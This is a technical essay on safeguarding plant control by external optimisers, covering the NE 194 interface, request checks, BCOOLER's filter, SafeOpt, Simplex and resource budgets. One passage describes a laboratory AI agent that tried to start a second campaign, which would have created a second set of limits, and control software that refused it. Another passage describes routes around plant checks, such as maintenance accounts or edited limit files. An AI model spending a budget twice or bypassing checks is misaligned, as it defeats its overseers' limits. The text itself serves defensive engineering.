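A queue and six steps suit occasional requests better than they suit model predictive control, in which a program repeatedly forecasts how the plant will behave and calculates the next adjustment, sometimes every few seconds. NE 194, the "NAMUR APC Interface", standardises the connection between a plant and outside programs of this kind (APC stands for advanced process control). NAMUR's catalogue dates it to 7 November 2024. The interface controls when the program may write to the plant and tests the values that pass between them.

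A state machine (a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them) governs switching the service on and off. NAMUR's summary describes defined processes for preparation, switch-on and switch-off, and describes how write access is managed. In the cooling plant, preparation might include confirming that readings are arriving and that the service's first setpoint is close to the current one. The plant controller would grant write access only after preparation and withdraw it at switch-off.

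While the program is on, the interface checks both the readings that go out and the setpoints that come back. It applies limits to their values and to how fast they change (gradients), and uses freeze times to help detect data that has stopped updating. Suppose the cooling plant allows water between 7 and 12 °C and a change of at most 0.5 °C every ten minutes. A jump from 7 to 12 °C stays within the allowed range but is too fast. The plant might also reject a temperature reading that has not changed for 20 minutes. Real readings usually fluctuate a little, so a constant one suggests a broken sensor or a stalled connection. The same test would help the water tank, where a level sensor stuck at 57 cm would let the inlet close when the tank was nearly empty.

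A watchdog checks whether the program is available. In a common design, the program must send a signal at regular intervals, and a timer at the plant runs out if the signal stops. The cooling plant could then raise an alarm and return to its fallback rule of water at 7 °C and fans at 80 per cent. The watchdog detects only a missing signal, so it would not catch a program that signals on time but sends bad setpoints.

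The equipment also has to withstand the return to the fallback rule. At the limit of 0.5 °C every ten minutes, going from 12 °C back to 7 °C would take 100 minutes. That may be gentle on the chillers, but it is far too slow if the hall is already overheating. So the owner has to decide separately how quickly the fallback controller may act.

NE 194 also covers partial operation. An operator might take over the fans by hand while the service continues to set the water temperature. The service then needs a signal that the fans are no longer following its suggestions, or it will misinterpret the results.

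### Refuse, clip, substitute or hand over

Suppose the cooling plant's water is at 9 °C and its fans are at 80 per cent, and the owner has capped the water at 9 °C for the night. The service suggests raising the water to 12 °C and slowing the fans to 70 per cent. The check has four possible outcomes.

| Response | What the plant runs | What the service should receive |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 9 °C and 80%, as before | The refusal and its reason, with no result for the suggested settings |
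| Clip to the limit | 9 °C and 70% | The result, the settings actually used and a note that the check changed them |
| Substitute | Another acceptable pair, such as 8 °C and 75% | The same as for clipping |
| Hand over | 7 °C and 80%, until the service is back in control | A notice that its suggestions are not in effect, and the settings in use |

Refusal is the simplest response, and NE 178 uses it, but it leaves the plant at its last accepted settings. Those may become unsuitable as the weather changes, so a plant that refuses several suggestions in a row may need to switch to its fallback controller. Clipping keeps more of the original suggestion. It works well when the settings are independent, but badly when they depend on each other, like the warm water and fast fans above.

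*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026), a study of drone flight, describes replacing an unsafe action with an acceptable one as a common set-up in reinforcement learning. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes replacing an unsafe action from projection, which moves it to the nearest safe one, as clipping does, and from masking, which lets the learner choose only from safe actions. Masking avoids wasted suggestions, but the learner needs the current limits, which a plant's operator may prefer not to share.

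### What the optimiser learns from a changed suggestion

In the clipping example, the plant runs at 9 °C and 70 per cent, the same settings as in round two of the earlier cooling example, so it uses 445 kW and the warmest air is 25.3 °C. If the plant's software sends back those readings without reporting the change to the suggested settings, the service wrongly records that water at 12 °C saves 55 kW and keeps the hall comfortably below 27 °C.

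Both parts of that record are false. In the earlier rounds, each extra degree of water temperature warmed the hall by about 0.6 °C. Water three degrees warmer would bring the hall to about 27.1 °C, over the limit. The check protected the hall tonight, but it also trained the service to treat an unsafe setting as safe. If the owner raises the cap next month, the service may suggest 12 °C again with high confidence.

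Recording the result against 9 °C corrects the data, and Vizier's users can make that kind of correction, as the cookie experiment showed. But the service may still suggest 12 °C again as it explores, because the surrogate has no result there and its prediction remains uncertain. The system therefore also needs to report to the service that it applied a limit.

The reason matters even more when the plant refuses a suggestion. If 12 °C is never allowed, it makes sense to mark the trial infeasible, so that Vizier gives it a bad score. But if the plant refused only because key staff were at lunch, the same mark would steer the service away from what could be the best setting. A plant can avoid this without revealing much by sending one code for "outside the permitted range" and another for "not at the moment".

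Reinforcement learning can be an exception to the advice to report the action actually taken. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) treats the safety filter and the system behind it as a single environment. For the learner, requesting 12 °C leads to 445 kW, because that is the result every time. Recording the requested action is then consistent, as long as the record is read as describing the plant and its check together, and the check, including its limit, stays the same. Otherwise, the record is misleading.

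Even a consistent record may not show which requests were closer to being acceptable. With the cap at 9 °C, requests for 10, 12 and 15 °C all produce the same result, a saving of 55 kW. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. A common remedy is to subtract from the learner's score a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. At 5 kW per degree, a request for 10 °C would score 55 − 5 = 50 and a request for 12 °C would score 55 − 15 = 40, which steers the learner back towards the limit. The penalty should stay out of the plant's energy records, since the plant saved 55 kW both times.

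Krasowski and colleagues compared the options on a simulated drone, using five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. Recording the requested action with a penalty gave the best performance and the fewest interventions, whether the check replaced unsafe actions or projected them. Recording the executed action helped with projection but made performance worse with replacement. One likely reason is that some algorithms improve their rule using the actions that rule chose, and an action chosen by the check does not fit that calculation. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) also distinguishes algorithms of this type, which must store the requested action, from others, which can store either.

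These results come from simulated machines and from programs that learn a rule for acting. A Bayesian optimiser that builds a model of the plant has a stricter requirement that each measurement be matched to the settings that produced it. The practical solution is to log the suggestion, the settings applied and the reason for any difference, so that each algorithm can use the fields it requires.

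*Safety Filtering While Training* warns that a learner trained with a safety filter may come to depend on it and perform poorly without it. This does no harm as long as the filter remains in place. It matters if an owner removes the filter because of a service's long record of good results, which the filter helped to produce.

### Why the check must sit outside the service

A supplier could build all these tests into the optimisation service, and duplicating some of them would reduce the number of refusals, but the plant would still need its own check. A software update, a programming error or an intruder could change both the service's suggestions and its internal limits. The service may also lack information that the check needs, such as whether a technician is working on a pump.

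Zhao and colleagues bar the optimiser from sending anything directly to the plant's core controls. An industrial computer at the plant checks the optimiser's suggestions. They object to a 2023 design that ran these checks on a public cloud, because this exposed the checks to attacks and made them depend on outside systems.

The design contains an exception that deserves some caution. An optimiser installed on the same local computer skips the first step, on the grounds that only the system's manager can install it. Since that step covers authorisation as well as authentication, the local optimiser is also not checked against the list of who may change what. The later steps still apply, so it cannot request an undefined change or exceed a limit. But an error in the local optimiser would face one fewer check than the same error in an optimiser running elsewhere.

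These checks fail if commands can reach the equipment another way. For example, the supplier of the cooling optimiser may also have a remote maintenance account that can write setpoints. If the check refuses 12 °C, someone using that account, or a script left over from commissioning, can still write 12 °C. The hall then warms up even though the log shows a refusal. Even a well-meant change made this way can alter the plant after the check has read its state but before it writes a new value. The service will then attribute the effects to its own last suggestion.

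Closing these routes is tedious because it has to be done device by device. Both the water tank and the stirrer use OPC UA, a communication standard for industrial machines. *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA* (2020) explains that OPC UA servers can set different access rules for each data point depending on who is connected, but that clients can connect without credentials if anonymous access is enabled. A plant also has equipment from many suppliers. NAMUR notes in its announcement of NE 201, a recommendation on identity and access management for automation devices, that suppliers offer different solutions and that users find the growing number of them increasingly hard to manage.

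Changing the rules is another way around the check, as with the autoscaler's configuration file. An account that can raise the motor's speed limit from 2,000 to 3,000 rpm needs at least as much protection as one that can send commands to the motor.

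## Safety limits: which suggestions may be applied at all

A request check compares each suggestion with limits that someone has chosen, so it protects the equipment only as well as those limits do. A safety limit is a bound that a suggestion may not cross, however large the expected saving. Some limits apply to actions, such as a rule that the chilled water setpoint must stay between 7 and 12 °C. Others apply to effects, such as a rule that the warmest air in the hall must not exceed 27 °C.

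An action limit has the form x ≤ a ≤ y, where a is the proposed setting and x and y are the lowest and highest permitted values. Software can test this before it sends anything to the plant, and the result does not depend on the weather. If y is 12 °C, the owner can guarantee that the check never passes a higher setpoint. An effect limit applies to a future plant reading, so software can test it only against a prediction, and a wrong prediction can let a harmful action through.

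*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review of 110 studies on real hardware, separates constraints in much the same way. It describes safety as straightforward when engineers can calculate a constraint before the experiment.

An owner could avoid relying on predictions by choosing an action range narrow enough for the worst conditions. If the hall needs water at 8 °C on the hottest day with every computer busy, a cap of 8 °C keeps it safe all year. On a cool night, the same hall might stay below 27 °C with water at 12 °C, but the cap rules out the warmer water and the energy it would save. To let the optimiser use warmer water on such nights, the owner has to rely on predictions for some of the limits.

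### Limits in two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a working system with both kinds of limit. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind worked with Trane Technologies, which provides building management systems, to control the machinery that chills water for air conditioning on a university campus and in a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Their program, BCOOLER, used a reinforcement learning algorithm similar to one that Google had used in its own data centres.

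BCOOLER chose a new action every five minutes and had about one minute to calculate it. Each action had 12 dimensions, including the water temperature for each chiller, the flow through some of the pumps, and the number of chillers, pumps and cooling towers to run. The program had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on sensor readings that those actions could affect.

In each cycle, the system went through these steps:

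1. BCOOLER generated about 100,000 sample actions that satisfied all the action constraints.
2. It predicted the energy use and the 24 constrained readings for each one.
3. It discarded every action with a predicted reading over the limit or too close to it.
4. It chose one of the remaining actions. In 95 per cent of cycles this was the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. In the other 5 per cent it was an uncertain one that might turn out better.
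5. The building management system ran its own safety checks on the chosen action and could change it before passing it to the equipment.

A day has 288 five-minute cycles, so BCOOLER explored about 14 times a day. It explored only among actions that had already passed both sets of constraints.

### A filter that counts uncertainty against an action

BCOOLER made its predictions with ten neural networks. All ten learned from the same data, but each started from different random values and received the data in a different order. The program used their average as the prediction and their spread (the standard deviation) as the uncertainty. An action passed only if, for every constrained reading,

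predicted mean + (α × uncertainty) ≤ limit

where α sets how cautious the filter is. Suppose the water leaving the plant may not exceed 7 °C, and α is 2. An action with a prediction of 6.2 °C and an uncertainty of 0.2 °C scores 6.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 6.6, so it passes. An action with a prediction of 6.0 °C and an uncertainty of 0.6 °C scores 6.0 + 2 × 0.6 = 7.2 and fails, even though its predicted temperature is lower. The networks disagree more about its result, so it has a greater chance of exceeding the limit.

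Both the filter and the scoring rule in Bayesian optimisation add a multiple of the uncertainty. This makes an unfamiliar setting harder to accept in the filter but more attractive under the scoring rule. A service can use both rules together to explore settings whose savings are uncertain while avoiding those whose temperatures are uncertain.

The mathematics does not determine α, so it has to be chosen. A higher value prevents more violations but leaves the optimiser fewer actions to choose from. Luo and colleagues used 1, at which the action with the 6.0 °C prediction would score 6.6 and pass. For an upper limit, the networks predicted the highest reading over the next 15 minutes instead of the average, because a short peak is enough to break the limit.

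The filter can fail because ten networks trained on the same data can make similar wrong predictions. Luo and colleagues found a related fault during development. Most of their historical data came from the building's ordinary control rules, which kept many settings constant. Networks trained on this data often predicted the readings from the weather and other conditions alone, without using the actions. They could still match past readings well, but they were useless for comparing actions. If a network predicts 6.5 °C for every setpoint from 4 to 11 °C, every setpoint in that range passes the filter.

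Ordinary accuracy scores were not enough to reveal the fault. The team found it by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. They corrected it by selecting the inputs for each group of predictions and by training only on data from periods when BCOOLER was in control, although they had about ten times as much data from periods under the ordinary rules. An owner who buys a service with such a filter could ask for the same test, because it requires only a model and an engineer who knows the plant.

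BCOOLER's designers built the program to meet the effect limits if its predictions were correct, and they accepted a small number of violations. They considered a firm guarantee impossible because the readings also depended on things outside the program's control, such as the weather.

### Getting the limits out of people's heads

Facility managers could judge whether a particular situation was acceptable. They found it much harder to list every rule in advance in a form that a program could use, because nobody had asked them to before. Some rules were complicated; one temperature limit, for example, depended on six other values, some measured by sensors and some chosen by the managers.

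The first list contained mistakes. In some cycles, no action satisfied all the constraints. For example, one rule might require two pumps whenever two chillers run, while another allows only one pump during maintenance. If the building needs both chillers that day, the program cannot propose any action. Luo and colleagues traced such conflicts and resolved them with Trane. They also compared BCOOLER's choices with those of the ordinary rules, found that the ordinary rules sometimes led to actions that BCOOLER's constraints prohibited, and relaxed those constraints.

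Both methods are good at finding limits that are too strict, because an unnecessary limit leaves evidence, such as an empty list of actions or a familiar setting that the program never uses. Missing limits are harder to find because they go unnoticed until the program does something a manager would have refused. As a result, unnecessary limits were probably loosened or removed faster than missing ones were added.

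The ordinary rules controlled each building by default, and BCOOLER's outputs took effect only after an operator switched on AI control. Control returned to the ordinary rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. Google's team and the building management provider could also switch BCOOLER off by hand. The operator then had to switch AI control on again before BCOOLER could resume.

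Once the operator had turned the switch, the plant applied a new action from BCOOLER every five minutes without anyone approving it. This was direct control, although Luo and colleagues call BCOOLER's outputs recommendations.

### What the trials measured

The team alternated control daily between BCOOLER and Trane's rules for about three months at each site. They left out the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. BCOOLER used about 9 per cent less energy on the campus and about 13 per cent less in the mixed-use building. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts these as genuine field results but notes that they come from two experiments, not a lasting rollout. Trane's rules had been improved before the trials, so the savings over a typical plant could be larger.

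BCOOLER kept to the effect limits about as often as the ordinary rules did. Both broke some of the limits, partly because they were too tight. This is good evidence that the savings did not come from letting conditions in the buildings get worse, but weak evidence that the filter works, because the trials were too short to test each safety measure separately. The filter, the managers' corrections and the building's own checks may each have prevented violations, but nobody knows how many each prevented.

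The savings were smaller when demand and outdoor temperatures were high. Luo and colleagues suggest that the equipment was then running close to its maximum, which left less room for choice. The trials took place between the cooler and warmer seasons, so they provide less evidence about the hottest weeks of the year, when a mistake would be hardest to correct.

### SafeOpt: expanding outward from safe settings

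BCOOLER began with months of records from a working plant, but a laboratory with a new process may know only one or two safe settings. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents SafeOpt, a method for this situation. One application was choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad choice could cause pain.

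SafeOpt starts with at least one setting that is known to be safe. It assumes that results change no faster than a known rate, called a Lipschitz constant, as the setting changes. If a result is within the safety limit by some margin, nearby settings must therefore also be safe. The algorithm tests one of those, and the result may prove that settings further out are safe.

Suppose the fans in the cooling plant stay at 70 per cent, and the hall never warms by more than 0.75 °C for each extra degree of water temperature. Suppose also that the hall's true temperature is never more than 0.2 °C above the reading. With water at 9 °C, the warmest air reads 25.3 °C, so it could be as warm as 25.5 °C. That leaves 1.5 °C below the limit of 27 °C. Dividing 1.5 by 0.75 gives 2, so water up to 11 °C is safe. If the plant tries the warmest permitted water each time, the range grows like this:

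| Water tried | Warmest air, measured | Highest it could be | Warmest water now known to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 °C | 25.30 °C | 25.50 °C | 11.00 °C |
| 11.0 °C | 26.50 °C | 26.70 °C | 11.40 °C |
| 11.4 °C | 26.74 °C | 26.94 °C | 11.48 °C |

The steps get smaller and the water never goes above 11.5 °C, although the hall would stay within its limit up to about 11.8 °C. The plant forgoes the last 0.3 °C so that the hall never overheats during the search.

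The full algorithm considers settings that might be the best so far and settings that might extend the safe range, and tests whichever has the most uncertain result. That setting is not always at the edge of the safe range. Sui and colleagues proved that, with a high probability set by the user, SafeOpt tests only safe settings and finds one close to the best it can reach. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extended the method to several separate limits.

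SafeOpt will never find a better setting if every route to it passes through unsafe ones. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which is about tuning mobile phone antennas, accepts the same restriction and uses experience from other antennas to choose a better starting set.

The proof also depends on the assumptions. If the hall warmed by 1.5 °C per degree once the water passed 10 °C, the first step, to 11 °C, would bring the warmest air to 27.4 °C. SafeOpt needs another assumption that is harder to check. It uses a Gaussian process to estimate the highest possible result, multiplying the uncertainty by a factor, β. The correct β depends on the unknown function's RKHS norm, a measure of how complicated the function is.

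Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that every implementation they knew of replaced the correct β with a rule of thumb, often 2, which means the proof no longer applies. To see whether this mattered in practice, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function with β set to 2, and 2,862 of the runs broke the safety limit. The figure comes from a single function, so it does not predict the failure rate in a real plant. In a related test on 100 functions, the share of models whose error bounds failed varied greatly from one function to another, and a user with a new process would not know beforehand which kind they had.

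Calculating β properly requires the RKHS norm, but Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers have no reliable way to derive this norm from what they know about a machine. They conclude that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice as long as the algorithms depend on it. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) partly addresses this problem with an algorithm that estimates the norm from data and has its own safety proof.

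Fiedler and colleagues instead propose LoSBO, which determines what is safe using only the maximum rate of change and a bound on measurement error, as in the table above. LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose among the safe settings, but a poor model can no longer make an unsafe setting look safe. Engineers can sometimes work out a maximum rate of change from physics or a detailed simulation. They can't safely measure it by trying settings on the plant, because they would need to know beforehand that those settings were safe.

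Recent work has often settled for fewer safety violations instead of none. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization* notes that rules of thumb for β can still produce useful caution, and researchers have used SafeOpt and its variants on drones, walking robots and other machines. It also cites a study in which wrong model settings led to safety violations. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) mentions an earlier study that cut violations by about 80 per cent when tuning an isotope separation process.

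*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a method that holds limit violations to a rate the user sets, by becoming more cautious whenever there have been too many. At a rate of 5 per cent, a plant with a five-minute cycle could break its limit about 14 times a day. That may be acceptable for a limit on shoppers' comfort, but not for a limit on the pressure in a chemical reactor.

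### Simplex: a trusted controller takes over

SafeOpt and BCOOLER's filter are designed to select safe actions in advance. Runtime assurance instead monitors the system as it operates and replaces the controller when necessary. Its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, has three parts: a capable controller that nobody has proved safe, a simpler backup that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an aircraft system that prevents collisions with the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

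The monitor must switch to the fallback controller early enough for that controller to keep the system within its limits. Suppose the cooling hall can warm by up to 0.2 °C a minute, and colder water takes four minutes to have an effect after the fallback controller takes over. The hall could warm by another 0.8 °C during those four minutes, so the monitor must switch at 26.2 °C or below to stay under 27 °C. If a sudden rise in computing could warm the hall by 0.3 °C a minute, the monitor would have to switch at 25.8 °C or below.

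Simplex guarantees safety whatever the capable controller does, provided that the monitor switches in time and the backup works from the state the system is in when it takes over. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that in the traditional design, engineers verify the monitor and the backup in advance. This is practical for a simple backup, but many good controllers are too complicated to verify.

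*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the backup with checks during operation. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes produced unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes how a system without a verified backup can calculate where the backup would take it and keep the latest safe path ready to use. This requires an accurate model of how the system moves, so the guarantee again depends partly on a prediction.

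BCOOLER's return to the ordinary rules resembles Simplex but offers less protection. One of its automatic triggers was a constraint violation above a tolerated size, so in that case the switch happened after the limit had been broken. The ordinary rules were familiar but had not been proven safe, and they broke some of the limits themselves.

### Do good limits make the optimiser's quality irrelevant?

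A supplier might argue that a plant's owner needs to inspect only the limits, because if the check stops every unsafe action, a bad optimiser can waste electricity but cannot cause damage.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that no learning algorithm, however badly it learns, can cause a failure if its actions pass through a perfect filter. The paper defines a perfect filter as one that changes an action only when the action would take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can be kept safe indefinitely. The proof requires that the system starts in a safe state and that neither the system nor the filter changes over time.

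The same work tested two filters on a simulated car. The first simulated the car taking each action and then switching to a backup policy, and allowed the action only if the car could reach a safe stop. There were no violations with this filter in five runs on each of two tasks. The second used a neural network to estimate which states were safe. It allowed some violations, though fewer than methods without a filter. The first filter depended on a stationary car being safe. A cooling plant has no safe stopped state, because the hall heats up if the plant stops.

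The supplier's argument is sound when the limits cover everything that could cause harm and the check does not depend on the optimiser. A fixed cap on water temperature and LoSBO's rule for choosing safe settings both meet the second condition. BCOOLER's filter does not, because the same networks predicted both the energy use and the readings that the filter tested. When those networks' predictions did not depend on the actions, the filter was as unreliable as the optimiser.

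#### A limit may be missing

Experience with BCOOLER suggests that people leave some limits off the list. The supplier could reply that an incomplete list does not count as good limits, but then the argument is true only by definition and no longer helps the owner, who cannot tell whether the list is complete.

A better optimiser can be more dangerous. If a plant has no limit on water use, a strong optimiser will probably discover that it can save electricity by using more water, and keep doing it, whereas a weak one might never discover this. A practical safeguard is to keep suggestions close to settings that the plant has run for years, since a danger that no limit covers would probably have appeared there already. This reduces the risk but gives up any savings from settings outside that range.

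#### The check and the optimiser may share a faulty sensor

In one of Luo and colleagues' buildings, the temperature sensor in a chiller read 2 °F higher than the one in the shared pipe that the chiller fed. The 45 °F limit applied to the pipe, and BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the pipe's reading to exactly 45 °F. The team counted this as an improvement, which was right if the pipe's sensor was correct. If that sensor was reading 2 °F too low, the water was really at 47 °F, and every record would still have shown BCOOLER keeping to the limit. A separate request check would have missed the error too if it used the same sensor.

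Adding an identical second sensor may not help either, because both could have the same fault. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on autonomous vehicles, notes that copies of a component share its design faults, and favours components that work in different ways. A cooling plant can also check sensor readings against physics. Nearly all the electricity that computers use becomes heat, which the plant must remove, so a temperature reading that does not fit the measured power and water flow is suspect.

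Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations*, build such physical laws into the predictions themselves. They trained their model on five days of data from a data centre in Malaysia and tested it on another two. Its average errors were within 5 per cent, compared with 7 to 9 per cent for a model that used data alone. The result is encouraging, but a test on two ordinary days gives little evidence of how the model would perform during a heatwave or after a pump failure, when the check would matter most. They tested the control method only in simulation.

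#### The best setting often lies on the limit

Warmer water usually saves electricity, so an optimiser tends towards the warmest water it can use. A prediction error that would be harmless in the middle of the range can then push the plant past its limit. If the plant aimed exactly at its limit, and errors were equally likely to be high or low, it would exceed the limit about half the time. With normally distributed errors and a correct estimate of their size, a margin of one standard deviation would reduce that to about 16 per cent, and a margin of two to about 2 per cent.

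The true rate could be higher because of how the filter selects actions. Among 100,000 candidates, some that would exceed the limit pass because the model underestimates their temperature, while some safe ones fail because it overestimates theirs. The actions that pass near the limit are therefore more likely to have underestimated temperatures, and the optimiser then picks the cheapest of them.

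The best defence is to set the limit well below the point of damage. If the computers can tolerate 30 °C for an hour, a limit of 27 °C leaves room for error, and briefly exceeding it does no harm. The owner can then treat 27 °C as a target with some tolerance and have a separate monitor act at 30 °C. Where even a brief excess causes damage, the equipment also needs a cut-out that does not depend on prediction.

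#### Permitted steps can add up

Suppose the cooling plant has a rate limit, like those in NE 194, that allows a step of 0.5 °C every five minutes. Twelve steps in an hour would raise the water temperature from 7 to 13 °C, even though each step passes the check. An absolute limit of 12 °C would stop the rise after ten steps, so a rate limit needs one beside it. The owner could also limit the total change in any hour to, say, 2 °C.

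Effects can accumulate even while every setting stays within its range. A hall's walls, floors and equipment warm slowly, and a filter that predicts only 15 minutes ahead may predict an acceptable temperature in every cycle until the plant no longer has enough capacity to cool everything down. Luo and colleagues faced a similar problem when choosing how many chillers to run. Each chiller could switch on and off no more than once every two hours, so they used fixed rules for that choice instead of the learned model. SafeOpt does not address accumulated effects, because Sui and colleagues assume that testing one setting does not change the conditions for the next.

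One approach is to check whether the system could still return to a safe state after applying a suggestion. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), a method for exploring unpredictable environments, adds a new state to its safe set only if the agent can reach it safely and return from it to states already known to be safe. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) considers more than the next manoeuvre, testing whether a command would leave a vehicle able to complete its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget.

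In the cooling plant, the check could test before each step whether the fallback controller, starting from the new conditions, could still keep the hall below 27 °C with every computer busy. A setpoint of 11 °C on a cool night might pass this test in the first hour and fail it in the third.

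## Budgets: limits on what a series of actions may use up

A safety limit applies to each suggestion separately, so a laboratory that runs only safe recipes can still use up all its solvent. A budget caps what a series of actions may use in total. If c(x) is the amount that action x uses and B is the cap, then n actions must satisfy

c(x₁) + c(x₂) + … + c(xₙ) ≤ B

Whether a suggestion fits the budget therefore depends on how much earlier actions have used. A recipe that needs 40 mL of solvent fits on Monday, when 300 mL is left, but not on Thursday, when 30 mL is left.

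### What budgets cap

| Resource | Example of a cap | When the used part comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Money | €1,000 of cloud computing a month | Next month |
| Runs | 20 experiments in a campaign | Never, within that campaign |
| Material | 500 mL of a solvent | When someone buys more |
| Instrument time | 30 hours on a shared instrument | Never, even if a run fails |
| Disruption | One of a program's five copies down at a time | When a replacement is running |
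| Tolerated failures | 1,000 failed requests in four weeks | As old failures drop out of the four weeks |

Kubernetes' *Disruptions* explains that the owner of an application can set a budget that limits how many of its pods are down at once because of voluntary actions, such as emptying a computer for repair. If an application should have five pods and its budget requires four, the cluster will evict one pod but not a second until a replacement is available. All five pods may still be replaced many times over a month. A hardware failure counts against the budget even though the budget cannot prevent it. If a broken computer has already taken down one pod, a program that needs to restart another, as the Vertical Pod Autoscaler does to resize it, has to wait.

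An error budget caps the number of failures. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, sets one out for a fictional online game at Google. The game should answer 99.9 per cent of requests correctly, so if it receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks, it may fail on 1,000 of them. Once it exceeds that number, the team stops all changes except security fixes and repairs to the most urgent faults until the service meets its target again. The policy stops changes because they cause roughly 70 per cent of outages, according to Thurgood.

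### Counting what is already spent

Suppose a laboratory sets a cap of 20 runs. Twelve have finished and five are in the queue, so 20 − 12 − 5 = 3 remain. Software that subtracts only the finished runs would accept 20 − 12 = 8 more. Once the queue emptied, the laboratory would have done 12 + 5 + 8 = 25 runs, five over the cap.

Optuna, an open-source optimisation library, has a cap that by default counts only completed trials. That suits someone who wants 20 usable results from a computer program and does not mind a few crashes. A failed chemical reaction still uses up its reagents, so a laboratory should choose the option that counts every trial.

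The safest time to deduct a run is when the check accepts it. Checking the balance and deducting the run must also be a single step, or two requests that arrive together could both use the last run. Red Hat's *PodDisruptionBudget* describes a similar precaution in Kubernetes, where the budget lists evictions that the server has processed but the budget's controller has not yet observed. If it is uncertain how much a run will use, the check can reserve the highest plausible amount and return the unused part later. For a reaction that needs between 20 and 35 mL of solvent, the check would reserve 35 mL and return 11 mL if the reaction used 24 mL.

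Spending is harder to track because costs are reported late. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a cap that pauses a service when its estimated cost exceeds the budget. The estimate lags behind actual use, so Google Cloud advises customers to set the cap slightly below their true limit and charges them for any excess. A campaign that costs €60 an hour can overspend by €180 if cost reports are three hours late.

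The owner of the resource should set the cap, and the component that sends jobs to the equipment should deduct what each job uses, because it handles every job. Vizier also caps the number of trials, the running time and the time without improvement, and it checks these caps before generating each new suggestion. But it doesn't count a run that a technician starts by hand unless someone reports it.

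According to Google Cloud, Vizier's minimum number of trials takes precedence over its maximum time. A study with a minimum of five completed trials and a maximum of one hour will continue past the hour until five trials are complete, which would take five days if each trial takes a day. Reaching a cap stops new suggestions, but trials already under way continue unless the user has switched on a separate setting that interrupts them.

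An agent can also spend a budget twice in other ways. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that chose which chemical samples to measure. In its laboratory campaign, the control software refused three requests for samples already in the queue and two attempts to start a second campaign on the same experiment. A second campaign would have created a second set of limits.

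### Putting a price on each run

A cap limits how much a series of runs can use, but it doesn't help choose runs that are worthwhile. A cost-aware optimiser factors cost into its choice of each run. Many versions start from expected improvement, an acquisition function that averages how far a run might beat the best result so far, counting anything worse as zero. If the best yield so far is 60 per cent, and a recipe has an even chance of yielding 68 or 50 per cent, its expected improvement is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4 percentage points.

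A popular rule divides a run's expected improvement by its cost. *Cost-Aware Bayesian Optimization for Prototyping Interactive Devices* (2026) compares the result to a rate of return. A run with an expected improvement of 4 and a cost of 1 scores 4, while one with an expected improvement of 10 and a cost of 5 scores 2, so the rule selects the first. With a budget of 5 units, five runs of the first kind seem to offer 20 points of improvement, against 10 from one run of the second.

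That sum is misleading because the laboratory will use only its best recipe. Suppose every cheap recipe is certain to yield 64 per cent and the expensive one is certain to yield 70. The rule runs a cheap recipe first. The other cheap recipes then offer no improvement. The expensive one would add 6 points, but it costs 5 units and only 4 remain in the budget. The campaign ends at 64 per cent when it could have reached 70.

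Astudillo, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Step Budgeted Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Evaluation Costs*, prove that there is no limit to how many times more the best strategy can gain than improvement per unit cost. In some problems it gains more than 1,000 times as much. In their construction, the runs that use little of the budget have almost predictable results and the runs that use a lot have very uncertain ones, and the rule spends the whole budget on the predictable runs. Plain expected improvement, which ignores how much of the budget each run uses, can do just as badly. It may spend everything on one run when many smaller ones were nearly as promising. These are worst cases, so the proof doesn't show how often real campaigns go wrong in this way.

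A run that uses a lot of the budget can also be worthwhile for what it reveals about other settings. Google's cookie bakers, for example, discovered the cayenne problem only when they baked on a large scale. Expected improvement counts the chance that a run will itself be the new best, but not how its result could improve later choices.

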